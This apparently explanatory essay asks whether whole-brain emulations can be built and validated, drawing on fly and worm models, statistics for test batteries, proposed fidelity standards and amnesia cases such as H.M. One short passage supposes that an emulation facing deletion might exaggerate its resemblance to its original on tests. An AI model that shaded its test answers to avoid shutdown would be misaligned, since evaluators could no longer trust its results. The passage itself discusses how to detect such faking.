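The student predicted the unrecorded neurons well above chance, while students without the teacher's wiring failed. The number of recordings it needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the number of neurons. If a million neurons mostly rise and fall together in 20 patterns, a modest number of recordings might be enough. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording.

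This is probably the most encouraging result so far for anyone hoping to emulate a large brain. But the student had exactly the same wiring as its teacher and differed only in its parameter values, an advantage that modellers of real brains would not have. A faithful emulation would also have to do much better than "well above chance".

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed how badly a search can go wrong when the wiring is unknown. They built two networks that add up an input over time. In the first, a pattern of activity persists by feeding back into itself. If the pattern returns a fraction λ of its own activity, it fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), where τ is a single neuron's time constant. With τ at 10 milliseconds and λ at 0.99, the memory lasts about a second.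 Such a network is called a line attractor because its activity can come to rest anywhere along a line of stable states.

In the second network, each stage passes its activity to the next. Every λ is zero, so no activity sustains itself, and the memory lasts only until the signal reaches the end of the chain.

The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a small model to the recordings. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both contained a line attractor, even though the chain had none. In an emulation, an error like this might make a mood persist long after the original person's would have faded. Qian and colleagues proved that some networks are safe from the problem, such as those in which every connection is equally strong in both directions, but brains are not wired that way. They recommend disturbing a circuit directly to check whether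 a supposed attractor is real.

Some modellers have begun to check fitted models this way in mice. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* fitted networks to recordings from mouse cortex and tested how well they predicted the effects of disturbing neurons with light. The predictions improved with some added biological constraints, including separate excitatory and inhibitory cells and neurons that fire in spikes. So building in known biology helps even without a complete wiring map.

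Stanford's digital twin project will attempt something much harder with much coarser data. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan for ten series of experiments. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. One scanner locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and in separate sessions another times it to within a millisecond. The team hypothesises that a model that must match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling what electrodes inside the brain could measure.

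The results from artificial networks give little support to this hypothesis. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks needed the wiring and recordings of individual neurons, and the Stanford team will have neither. Because the scanners measure only combined activity, the problem resembles working out a and b from a + b. Varied scenes will provide many different sums, which should help. The team plans to validate the model against new conditions, other datasets and simpler models, but if those tests use only scanner data, a model could pass them with the wrong activity inside each cubic millimetre. Recordings from patients who already have brain electrodes for medical reasons would be a better test.

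### What works and what is human

Critics of emulation research argue that filling gaps with machine learning removes the main reason to trust an emulation. People expect an emulation to have human motives because it copies a human brain, and each part that builders fit instead of copying weakens that expectation. Builders can easily score whether a program answers correctly or finishes a job, but they have no comparable score for whether its parts work as they would in a person. Many more settings produce a useful emulation than produce one that is both useful and human. A project that tunes its emulation until it performs well is therefore likely to end up with one that is capable but only partly human.

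One of these critics imagines an emulation that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. This is plausible because behavior over 30 seconds depends mostly on fast dynamics, while long-term plasticity has little time to change anything. If builders score candidates on 30-second trials, the plasticity rules hardly affect the score, so the search could settle on almost any rules that do no immediate damage. The emulation would pass its trials and then, over the following weeks, learn from its experiences in ways that the person would not.

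Builders could run longer trials, but these would take a lot of computation. A million candidates each running for one simulated day would add up to about 2,700 years of experience, and some of the discarded candidates might be able to suffer.

The lobster circuits are strong evidence that many settings can do the same job, but the evidence that a search will usually find an unnatural one is weaker. Among Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 versions, those that did better at the task also tended to respond to motion more realistically (correlation 0.60). So when the wiring is fixed, searching for settings that work can also lead towards natural ones.

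Harder tasks may help too. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* found that networks trained on more demanding tasks developed more similar activity and behaved more alike on unfamiliar inputs, even though their connection strengths became less alike. If builders tuned an emulation on a wide range of difficult tasks, separate attempts might therefore converge on similar behaviour. But they could all converge on the same inhuman behaviour, because the score would not reward behaving like a human.

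Better performance can also be mistaken for greater fidelity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks whose starting connections follow measured wiring from mouse visual cortex. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. This suggests that the wiring is useful, which gives AI developers a reason to be interested, but it does not show that the networks make decisions as a mouse does.

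The result could also be more benign. If lobsters really do produce the same rhythm with different settings, a wrong setting for one lobster may be right for another. Likewise, a fitted human emulation might have the mind of a normal person who never existed. It would fail as a copy of the original but would not be especially dangerous. However, the fitted values would have to be related to one another as they are in real people, under stress as well as at rest, and a search won't necessarily preserve relationships that don't affect its score.

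### How far more data would help

One reply to the critics is that builders can narrow the possibilities with more recordings, and especially with perturbation experiments, which activate or silence chosen neurons and measure how others respond. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's parameters. If two neurons usually fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. An experimenter can test this by activating one of the two and seeing whether the other responds.

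This would be a huge undertaking in a whole brain, but *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests, based on the fly's wiring, that activity mostly stays within small, largely independent groups of neurons. Researchers might then be able to test one group at a time instead of trying every combination across the brain. However, the analysis relies on a simplified model of how signals spread, and only perturbation experiments can show whether it is right. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have proposed measuring how each neuron's output depends on its inputs throughout the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

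So far, researchers have shown that extra data narrows the possibilities in artificial networks and a few well-studied circuits, but not in a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and that very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same individual.

The evidence that a search could find the right values is weakest for plasticity rules, where the critics' argument is strongest. Neither of the two fly models learns while it runs, so their success is little evidence that a search could find the right rules. To narrow those rules down, researchers would need long-term measurements of synapses under a range of chemical conditions, which they still largely lack.

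Controlling chosen neurons with light and watching dopamine with sensor proteins both usually require genetic changes to the cells. In people, researchers are mostly limited to drugs, magnetic stimulation and implanted electrodes, none of which can target each type of neuron separately. Builders of a human emulation would therefore have to rely heavily on rules learned from animals, with few ways to check whether those rules hold in people.

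### Compressing an emulation

Builders might also use a search after they have a working emulation, to find a version that needs less computing power. A rough 2026 estimate is that running a human emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. Builders could train a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a process that AI engineers call distillation.

This would avoid some of the problems of fitting a model to a living brain. Builders could record every simulated neuron, disturb any of them, and restart the emulation from the same state as often as they liked. They could also put the emulation under simulated stress and check whether the student responded the same way. If they fitted the student only to the emulation's speech and actions, they would lose most of this advantage.

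But a smaller network may be unable to use the same mechanisms. Qian and colleagues point out that a chain with too few stages cannot hold a memory for long, so a small student can imitate a long chain's memory only through self-sustaining feedback. A compressed emulation might therefore have attractors that the full one lacked, even with complete recordings of the teacher. It would also inherit any errors in the full emulation.

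Compression would probably work best over short periods. A few seconds of behaviour provide many training examples and take little computation to produce. Builders who wanted to capture how someone's beliefs change over a year would have to run the full emulation for a simulated year, probably many times with different experiences. Even at five times human speed, each run would take more than ten weeks. A compressed copy could therefore match the original well in conversation long before anyone knew whether it would change its mind as the original would. A copy that matched only the original's behaviour would also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

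## Testing an emulation against its original

A copy that matches its original's behaviour can still work differently inside, so testers would have to examine its parts as well as its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's three main challenges. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of neural activity. For human emulations, Linssen and Koene propose a battery that covers both the network's activity and the emulated person's skills. Together these proposals suggest six stages of testing, from single cells to weeks of ordinary life. If a model fails an early stage, testers need not run the slow and expensive ones.

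### From single cells to weeks of life

Testers can start by comparing single model neurons with electrode recordings, because this doesn't require running the whole brain. For a human emulation, the comparison would usually be indirect, since the scan destroys the original brain. Testers would rely on the few cells that doctors had recorded while the person was alive, or on cells of the same type from other people. If a model neuron differs from another person's cell, the cause may be an error in the emulation or a normal difference between the two people.

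The second stage compares the activity of whole networks. Because this activity is chaotic, an emulation can't match its original spike for spike, so testers compare statistics instead. Linssen and Koene list how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly cells fire together and whether particular sequences recur. Testers need several measures because a model can easily match one of them and still differ on others. For example, a neuron that fires every 200 milliseconds and a neuron that fires a burst of ten spikes every two seconds both average five spikes per second, but the intervals between their spikes are very different.

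Ideally, the recordings come from the same individual as the wiring. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a preliminary dataset from Google Research that contains both for one larval zebrafish. Researchers could build a model from the fish's wiring and part of its recorded activity, then test it on the rest of the activity.

Next, testers disturb the emulation and see whether it responds as the original did. This can distinguish models that look identical in normal conditions. While the person is alive, researchers could record brain waves after a magnetic pulse to the scalp, after a night without sleep and after a dose of a sedative, then later repeat the tests on the emulation. The sedative would have to be simulated, so that test would also check whether the builders had included the receptors the drug acts on.

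The fourth stage consists of ordinary cognitive tests. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter N steps earlier, which tests working memory. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well someone changes strategy when the feedback changes. Some tests need several abilities at once. For example, keeping a running total of spoken numbers takes hearing, attention, memory and arithmetic. A test like this is good at detecting a problem but does little to identify which ability is impaired.

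Memories of the person's own life need separate tests. Suppose that before the scan the person correctly answered 70 of 100 questions about their past. An emulation that answers a random 70 correctly will get the same score, but it will match the original on only about 58 questions (49 that both get right and 9 that both get wrong). Testers should therefore compare the answers question by question. They should also ask about events that never happened, in case the emulation fills gaps with inventions, and hide the person's answers from the builders, who might otherwise use them to fit the model.

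A frozen emulation could do well on all of this. Testers would have to watch it for weeks to detect the problem. They could introduce the emulation to a stranger and ask for the stranger's name eight days later, or teach it a card game and plot how fast it improved. They would also screen for psychiatric symptoms over the same period. By then the original could no longer take the same tests, so testers would need earlier records of how quickly that person learned and forgot.

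### Agreement with the original

Every stage measures how closely the emulation agrees with the original, and a better performance can be a worse result. Linssen and Koene give the example of dyslexia. If the original had it, the emulation should have it too, and fluent reading would be a sign that something had changed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* contrasts this with testing in AI, where a program that finds its way through a maze efficiently has succeeded, whatever its internal workings. (Linssen and Koene both work at the foundation, which promotes brain emulation.)

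People's scores vary from day to day, so testers must decide how large a difference matters. Suppose a person's score on a test typically varies by 3 points around their average. If the original and a perfect copy each take the test once, their scores will typically differ by 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. To limit false alarms to 5%, testers would have to ignore any difference smaller than about 8 points. If each takes the test nine times and testers compare the averages, that threshold falls to about 3 points.

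The original gets practice from taking a test repeatedly, which changes the score. Testers can avoid this with an emulation by restoring it to a saved state before each repeat, so that it has no memory of earlier attempts. To make the comparison fairer, they could give the original a different version of the test each time.

An emulation might also exaggerate its resemblance to the original if it expects to be deleted after a poor result. Psychologists already build questionnaires that detect inconsistent or exaggerated answers, and Linssen and Koene recommend using such methods. These would work best on self-reports, which are easier to fake than the intervals between neural spikes.

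### False alarms and lucky passes

Even a perfect copy will fail some measures in a large test battery. With 200 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a perfect copy fails 200 × 0.05 = 10 on average. Its chance of passing all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. A rule that an emulation must pass every measure would therefore reject almost every good one.

A perfect copy would fail about 10 measures on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Only about one perfect copy in 40 would fail more than 16, so 25 failures would be strong evidence of a defect. An emulation with only ten failures could still be defective. A perfect copy's failures should be scattered across the battery, so ten failures that all involve learning new facts would probably mean that the emulation can't form memories.

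Testers could then give the emulation fresh versions of the ten tests it failed. A perfect copy would fail each again only 5% of the time, for an average of about half a test in total, whereas a real defect would keep causing failures. Testers could instead require a larger difference before counting a test as failed, but they would then miss more small defects. The arithmetic also assumes that the measures are independent, but many would not be, since one bad night's sleep can lower a dozen scores at once.

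A test can also pass a bad emulation, and tuning emulations against the test makes this much more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad emulations. If builders try 100 bad candidates at random, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. In practice, builders use earlier scores to choose later candidates, so a bad one tends to pass sooner than it would in random trials. A passing score is therefore little evidence that an emulation is good if the builder searched through many candidates and kept the one that passed.

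A test no longer counts as evidence of fidelity once builders have used it to tune an emulation. The same is true if an emulation fails a test and the builders then change the emulation and repeat the test. An outside body would have to keep some tests secret and replace them as builders used them up. Questions about a dead person's life would be especially hard to replace, because nobody could ask that person for more.

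Testers should also find out which faults the battery misses. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with alternative versions of the same model. Testers could damage some of these, for instance by removing plasticity or giving one cell type the wrong receptor. If the damaged versions passed, the battery would need better tests.

### The embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, released a video of its virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, then walking on and starting to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

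According to Eon Systems' own technical account, the fly works in a loop of four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons and turns it into commands such as "turn" or "walk forward".
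4. The virtual body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Eon acknowledges that this may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the output neurons are *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them, and Eon picked a few by hand. Two types control steering and another controls forward speed. The engineers also set the strength of each effect partly by hand, such as how sharply the fly turns when a steering neuron fires faster. A pre-trained controller then moves the legs. Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict the car's path without simulating the engine.

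Eon also acknowledges that its model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and handles only a few senses and behaviours. It warns against treating the emulation as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the emulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, has argued that uploading comes in degrees.

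The fly would fail several stages of the battery. It would fail many of the single-cell tests because its neurons are identical, and the network tests because they are silent at rest. It would also fail any test that depended on experience, because the model cannot learn. It would do best at the perturbation stage because the brain model had already made correct predictions, but the video adds almost nothing to that evidence.

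### Replacing the brain

The short script that critics proposed in place of the brain model would need only three rules: groom when dusty, eat when touching food, and otherwise walk towards food. Carboncopies Foundation explains that this would be enough because the controllers smooth out whatever commands they receive, turning even badly timed signals from the brain model into proper steps. The scene also presents one thing to do at a time, so the brain model never has to choose between two reasonable actions. Viewers might misread the flickering neurons beside the fly, which belong to the largely decorative visual model.

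This criticism shows that viewers can't tell from the video whether the brain model is right or wrong. It also suggests a control experiment. Engineers would run the fly with the real connectome, with a scrambled one, and with a short script in place of the brain, keeping the body, scene and output neurons the same. They would then score each version by how closely it matched films of living flies. If all three scored equally well, the wiring would have contributed nothing that the test could detect.

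A completely random scramble could be a poor control because it might silence the network or send it into something like a seizure, and almost any wiring would look good by comparison. A fairer control would keep the number and strength of each neuron's connections and change only which cells they reach. The scene should also be harder, such as dust and sugar arriving together, because a script's fixed priorities would then be more likely to differ from a fly's.

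Shiu and colleagues' earlier test with shuffled connection strengths covers part of this experiment. It is good evidence that the wiring matters for one step between tasting and eating, but not that the wiring matters for the rest of what the embodied fly does.

In a more striking control, described in *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to train a separate network to turn the worm's motor activity into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless, but it shows that a virtual fly can pass a test based only on realistic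 walking even when its nervous system is modeled on a worm's.

The sphinx differs somewhat from Eon's method. Its builders trained the network between the brain and the legs, whereas Eon describes choosing its brain-to-body links by hand and using ready-made controllers. Brunton and colleagues also asserted without testing that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's. One of the journal's reviewers asked them to run that comparison and to try a shuffled connectome. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so a real rhythm from the worm may have driven the fly's steps. If so, walking is unusually easy to fake, and steering by sight might be harder to fake.

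The same reviewer asked how the builders could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known it from the start. They could have found out from the earlier stages of the battery, but not from the model's behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly has the internal compass found in living flies, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. A worm has no such ring. The foundation also suggests checking whether the digital fly moves between internal states as a real one does, and whether it has a particular fly's memories.

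### Flies that play video games

Eon's shortcut of using a ready-made leg controller may soon be unnecessary. On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a finished map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. According to Januszewski and Jain, it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest complete map by number of neurons. Unlike the map behind Eon's fly, it includes the nerve cord, so modellers could try to simulate the neurons that coordinate the legs. The body would then be less likely to mask errors in the simulated brain.

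The map will also help testers set tolerances. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of male and female flies, so they can begin to measure how much individuals vary where the sexes do not differ. Testers need that figure to decide whether a model is within a fly's normal variation. But the map helps little with the first stage of the battery. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* sorts the neurons into 11,691 types, and someone would have to record from living cells of each type to check that the models respond correctly.

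Within days, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes software engineer Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program turns the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells, which is meant to teach the fly to avoid damage. This can work only if the model also has a rule for how dopamine changes synapses, which a wiring map does not supply. A clip from a similar project with Super Mario 64 showed Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

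A more successful demonstration showed a fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. But its author acknowledged that the model was overtrained on one track and could not play others. This is a simple case of a tuned test, because the model was fitted to the same track it was tested on. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), adds that the model made little use of visual input. He also examined the code he could find for other demonstrations, and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have produced the behavior by itself. Others adjusted the connectome's own connections until the model played well, so those connections were no longer the fly's.

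None of these projects could compare its results with a real fly's, because flies do not play Doom. A high score could show that the wiring is useful for computing, but not that the model is like a fly.

### A worm circuit on a robot arm

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm *C. elegans*, goes much further in the early stages of the battery. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each with a realistic shape and several compartments, along with 14 families of ion channel and 96 muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its builders compared five of the neuron models with electrode recordings from real cells. This is far better than giving every cell the same properties, but it leaves most of the neurons without a direct check. The builders also used recordings of activity across the worm's brain to constrain the model, so a match with those recordings would not be independent evidence.

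In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (September 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues used a simulated worm circuit to control a robot arm. Three members of the team had also worked on BAAIWorm. The team kept the strengths of the circuit's synapses fixed. One trained network turned camera images into 15 signals for the sensory neurons, and another turned the activity of 80 motor neurons into arm movements.

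The arm successfully pushed a cup in 18 of 20 trials in normal conditions, and in 15 or 16 when the team added noise to the images, turned off lights, changed the background or moved objects. A standard robot-control program succeeded in 16 trials in normal conditions but only 8 to 14 with these changes.

The team also ran the kind of control that the Eon fly lacks. The second trained network received camera information directly as well as through the worm circuit, so it might have done the task without the circuit's help. To test this, the team replaced the circuit with four common kinds of artificial network and left everything else the same. None of the replacements succeeded in more than 45% of disturbed trials. One was a reservoir, a fixed network of the kind that Brunton and colleagues expected to do as well as a worm's brain. So at least in this task, the worm circuit was not interchangeable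 with a generic network.

The reason for the advantage is unclear because the team did not test a version with the worm's wiring scrambled and its detailed neurons kept. Membranes that respond gradually to input can smooth out noise, and they might do so however the neurons were connected. The experiment is good evidence that the circuit as a whole helped the robot, but not that BAAIWorm behaves like a worm, because it measured success at a task that no worm performs.

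### Minimum standards and liability

Linssen and Koene propose that the law should set a minimum acceptable fidelity for human emulations, much as human rights law sets minimum standards for the treatment of people. The rules would include a standard set of tests. They expect companies to sell emulations at different prices and levels of detail, and worry that people who could afford only the cheapest would live with mental or physical impairments.

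A minimum standard would have to be relative to the original. If the law required a certain memory score, a faithful emulation of someone with dementia would fail, and a builder could pass by giving the emulation a better memory than the patient's. The standard could not safely rely on a single average. An emulation that agreed with its original on 98% of measures could still be unable to learn anything new, if the other 2% were the tests of learning. A standard could also follow Zanichelli and colleagues, who first ask whether a model has the properties needed to count as an emulation at all, and then measure its accuracy separately.

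Operators could also change an emulation after it passed a test. Linssen and Koene point out that, while an emulation is running, software can replace every neuron of one type with a version that needs less computation, in one brain region or all of them, as demand changes. A certificate issued last month would be weak evidence of how faithful the emulation is under today's settings. Regulators would need to test at unannounced times or require operators to keep a record of every change.

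Linssen and Koene want clear liability for two kinds of harm. A faulty upload may leave an emulation with defects from the start, or an operator may damage it later by running it for a long time at too low a fidelity. In either case, the emulated person would have to show that a deficit was new, which would be difficult without thorough tests from before the scan. Even with such tests, an operator could reply that a perfect copy also fails some of them. Regular testing after the upload would help establish when the damage began. A person might also be unable to leave a bad operator if the emulation ran only on that company's hardware.

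No standard for testing emulations is ready to use. Linssen and Koene say that nobody knows which existing tests are necessary, which overlap or what scores would be good enough, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. Eon announced in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying fidelity and would ask for comments. Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to improve validation methods. It would be better if someone else set the passing score, because both organisations want emulation to succeed and Eon would be selling the emulations it tested.

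### When uploading changes the person

Even a perfect copy might soon differ from its original. Someone who wakes up without a biological body, perhaps after expecting to die, could reasonably develop different needs, goals and religious beliefs. Linssen and Koene warn that this would confound any comparison, especially on personality tests. They suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload, in carefully defined conditions, before the person has had time to change.

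That would help with memory and reasoning, but it conflicts with the need to watch the emulation for weeks. Errors in plasticity rules take time to show, and even a healthy person would be adapting to a new life over the same period. If an emulation became withdrawn after a month, testers would not know whether a plasticity rule was wrong or the person was grieving.

Builders might partly separate errors in the model from natural reactions to uploading by running a second, more detailed emulation from the same scan and giving it the same experiences. Both would know they were uploads, so a difference that kept appearing in repeated runs would probably come from the model. But if both changed in the same way, testers would still have to decide whether the change was a natural reaction to uploading or an error that both versions shared.

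## Predicting which mental abilities survive

People with damaged brains are the best guide for predicting which abilities a given defect in an emulation will impair. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* revisits three patients: Gage, whose frontal lobe injury changed his behaviour, Leborgne, who lost fluent speech, and H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories. What each man lost depended on where the damage was. The comparison with emulations is loose, because a wrong plasticity rule is not confined to one place, but it suggests some likely patterns of impairment.

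| Defect | Probably impaired | Probably kept | Nearest human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term plasticity | New facts, events and skills | Conversation, old knowledge | Dense amnesia |
| Scattered missing synapses | Weakly stored memories | Most general knowledge | Early Alzheimer's disease, in part |
| Wrong timing or neuromodulation | Attention, working memory | Vocabulary | Delirium |
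| Errors in small, deep structures | Wakefulness or new memory | Varies widely | Small strokes in the thalamus |
| Wrong plasticity rules | Learning, then whatever it alters | Nearly everything, at first | Long-term use of a drug |

### A frozen emulation and H.M.

H.M. had severe epilepsy, and in 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes him and nine other patients. Nineteen months after the operation his IQ was 112, up from 104 before it, and he had no detectable trouble with perception or reasoning. But he scored only 67 on a memory scale where the average is 100. He gave the date as March 1953 and denied having had a conversation that ended just before the examination. Another patient, a doctor with an IQ of 122, had been in the hospital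 for six weeks but said he didn't recognise it because he had arrived the night before.

People with amnesia like this can usually still talk normally and use much of what they learned before it began. According to Allen (2018), in *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, they often remember very little after more than 30 seconds of distraction. But *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* reports that such patients recalled three-letter words as well as healthy people did after delays of up to 12 seconds.

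A frozen emulation, whose synapses undergo no lasting change, could probably still hold a thought for a few seconds through fast neural dynamics. It could answer a question about its childhood but would forget the question once the conversation moved on. It would also keep believing that it was the day of the scan.

This comparison is too optimistic in one way, because H.M. could still learn skills. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he learned the layout of his house by walking through it every day. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* warns against overinterpreting the mirror experiment, because H.M. received and used spoken instructions each time. Still, something in his brain must have changed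 for him to improve from one day to the next. Nothing comparable would change in a frozen emulation, so it would not improve with practice.

This could cause trouble as soon as the emulation woke up. It could never learn to control an unfamiliar simulated body, so builders would have to adjust the body to suit the brain. For example, if its simulated tongue responded slightly differently from the original, its speech might stay slurred permanently.

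In other ways H.M. was worse off than a frozen emulation would be. He lost part of his memory of the three years before his operation, whereas a frozen emulation would still have its hippocampus and should keep most memories from the three years before its scan. Allen also notes that many people with amnesia struggle to imagine a coherent scene. If that ability depends on activity in the hippocampus rather than on new learning, a frozen emulation might be able to picture next summer's holiday in detail, although it would then forget having done so.

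### Lost memories and short attention

Missing synapses might not damage old memories in proportion to the number missing. Suppose someone recalls a face only if each neuron in a certain group receives at least 80 of its 100 usual inputs. If software misses 11% of synapses at random, as it did in the mouse reconstruction, a typical neuron will receive 89 inputs and fewer than one in 100 will fall short. If the neurons need 90 inputs, more than half will fall short, and the memory will probably be lost. Nobody knows the real thresholds, but memories whose neurons have few inputs to spare would fail first.

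Damage could also make the emulation recall the wrong memory. If the remaining inputs fit another memory better, the network might settle into that one, and the emulation might confidently describe one cousin's wedding when asked about another's.

The location of the errors would probably matter too. Allen notes that amnesia commonly affects recent memories more than distant ones. A cluster of errors in the hippocampus might therefore erase memories from the few years before the scan but leave childhood memories intact, while errors scattered across the cortex could affect memories of any age.

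Working memory is vulnerable for a different reason, which is that it probably depends partly on activity that sustains itself, so small errors shared by many connections can have large effects. In the feedback circuit that Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues modelled, a pattern that returns 99.9% of its own activity lasts about 10 seconds. If every connection in the loop is 1% too weak, the pattern lasts only about 0.9 seconds. If every connection is 0.2% too strong, the activity grows instead of fading. Living circuits are probably less sensitive to such errors, but a frozen emulation would lack the slow adjustments that help stabilise them.

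Vocabulary should survive such errors better, because synapses store a word's meaning even when the person isn't thinking about it. *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (Baddeley, 2021) describes patients with poor short-term memory but good long-term memory, the opposite of H.M.'s problem. An emulation with the same deficit might define "harbour" correctly but be unable to repeat a phone number.

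Delirium shows how badly a brain can work when its wiring is intact but its chemistry is disturbed. An infection or a drug can cause it within hours, and it affects roughly a quarter of older patients in hospital. Its main symptom is inattention, so a patient may know the months but be unable to recite them backwards. Some also hallucinate. Many patients recover within days without relearning what they knew, so their brains must have retained that knowledge throughout. An emulation with the wrong chemistry might have similar symptoms permanently.

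### What brains can lose

The amount of damage is a poor guide to its effects. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet a few people born without one have learned to walk and talk, usually late and with some clumsiness. The cortex holds about 16 billion. All the other structures together hold fewer than 1 billion, but they include the thalamus and the brainstem, which a person needs to wake up, so an emulation could reproduce 99% of someone's neurons correctly and still be unable to wake.

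A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online discussion of a plan for emulating humans, similarly argued that losing 1% of the brain's neurons could be catastrophic, because it could mean losing the whole thalamus. People might not notice a much larger loss if it were spread thinly enough.

Two surgical accidents in Scoville and Milner's series show how much the effect of brain damage depends on its location. In one operation, the surgeon's suction tube injured a small area deep in the brain, and the patient immediately fell into a coma, then remained in a stupor for three days. In another, a tool that seals blood vessels with heat damaged the midbrain, with a similar result. H.M. lost tissue extending 8 centimetres back from the tips of both temporal lobes, but was merely drowsy for a few days.

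Small structures matter for memory as well. *Looking beyond the hippocampus* describes Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia common among alcoholics, in which the pea-sized mammillary bodies shrink. Nearby structures are almost always damaged too, so researchers still argue about which damage causes the amnesia.

At the other extreme, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy in children. The children lose about half their cortex, or 8 billion neurons, yet most can walk and talk afterwards. Adults can tolerate a lot of damage if it comes slowly. Some brain tumours widen by only about 4 millimetres a year and can grow into language areas with little effect on speech, whereas a stroke in the same place can leave someone unable to speak within minutes.

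The children's remaining hemispheres took over some of the lost functions, often starting before surgery because the other hemisphere was already diseased. Slow tumours also give the rest of the brain time to reorganise. Both kinds of reorganisation require plasticity, which a frozen emulation lacks, so these cases do not show that it could manage with half a brain.

A better comparison is with patients soon after an injury. One woman in Scoville and Milner's series lost the hippocampus on one side, and for a few weeks her memory was about as bad as if she had lost both. Sixteen months later it was normal. A frozen emulation with the same damage might stay as impaired as she was in those first few weeks. But this comparison may be too pessimistic, because some of her memory loss may have come from the dangerous swelling of her brain, which an emulation wouldn't have.

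An emulation with working plasticity could recover from some of its builders' mistakes, but this might take months of simulated time. If its plasticity rules were wrong, it might reorganise itself into something worse.

### Would a forgetful emulation be useful?

Sceptics argue that an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, which already exists and costs far less to run. In their view, people are valuable because they can work out things they did not know, over hours or months, and that requires lasting changes to the brain.

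One participant in the 2023 discussion asked whether an emulation without plasticity could solve the problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad if it were made from a gold medallist scanned on the way into the exam. The participant guessed that it could, having once heard a medallist describe answers that seemed to appear suddenly after intense thought. A sceptic replied that it might get a decent score, but only because the medallist had spent months learning how to solve such problems. The sceptic also thought that a frozen emulation of the string theorist Ed Witten would know a great deal of string theory but could not write groundbreaking new papers.

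H.M.'s case suggests that even the exam would be difficult. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, and H.M. forgot each task as soon as he started another. The emulation might spend 20 minutes on a dead end, forget it, and try it again. It could keep notes, but it could hold only a few in mind at once. AI systems have also reached gold-medal standard since the discussion, so an emulation that passed would not offer anything new.

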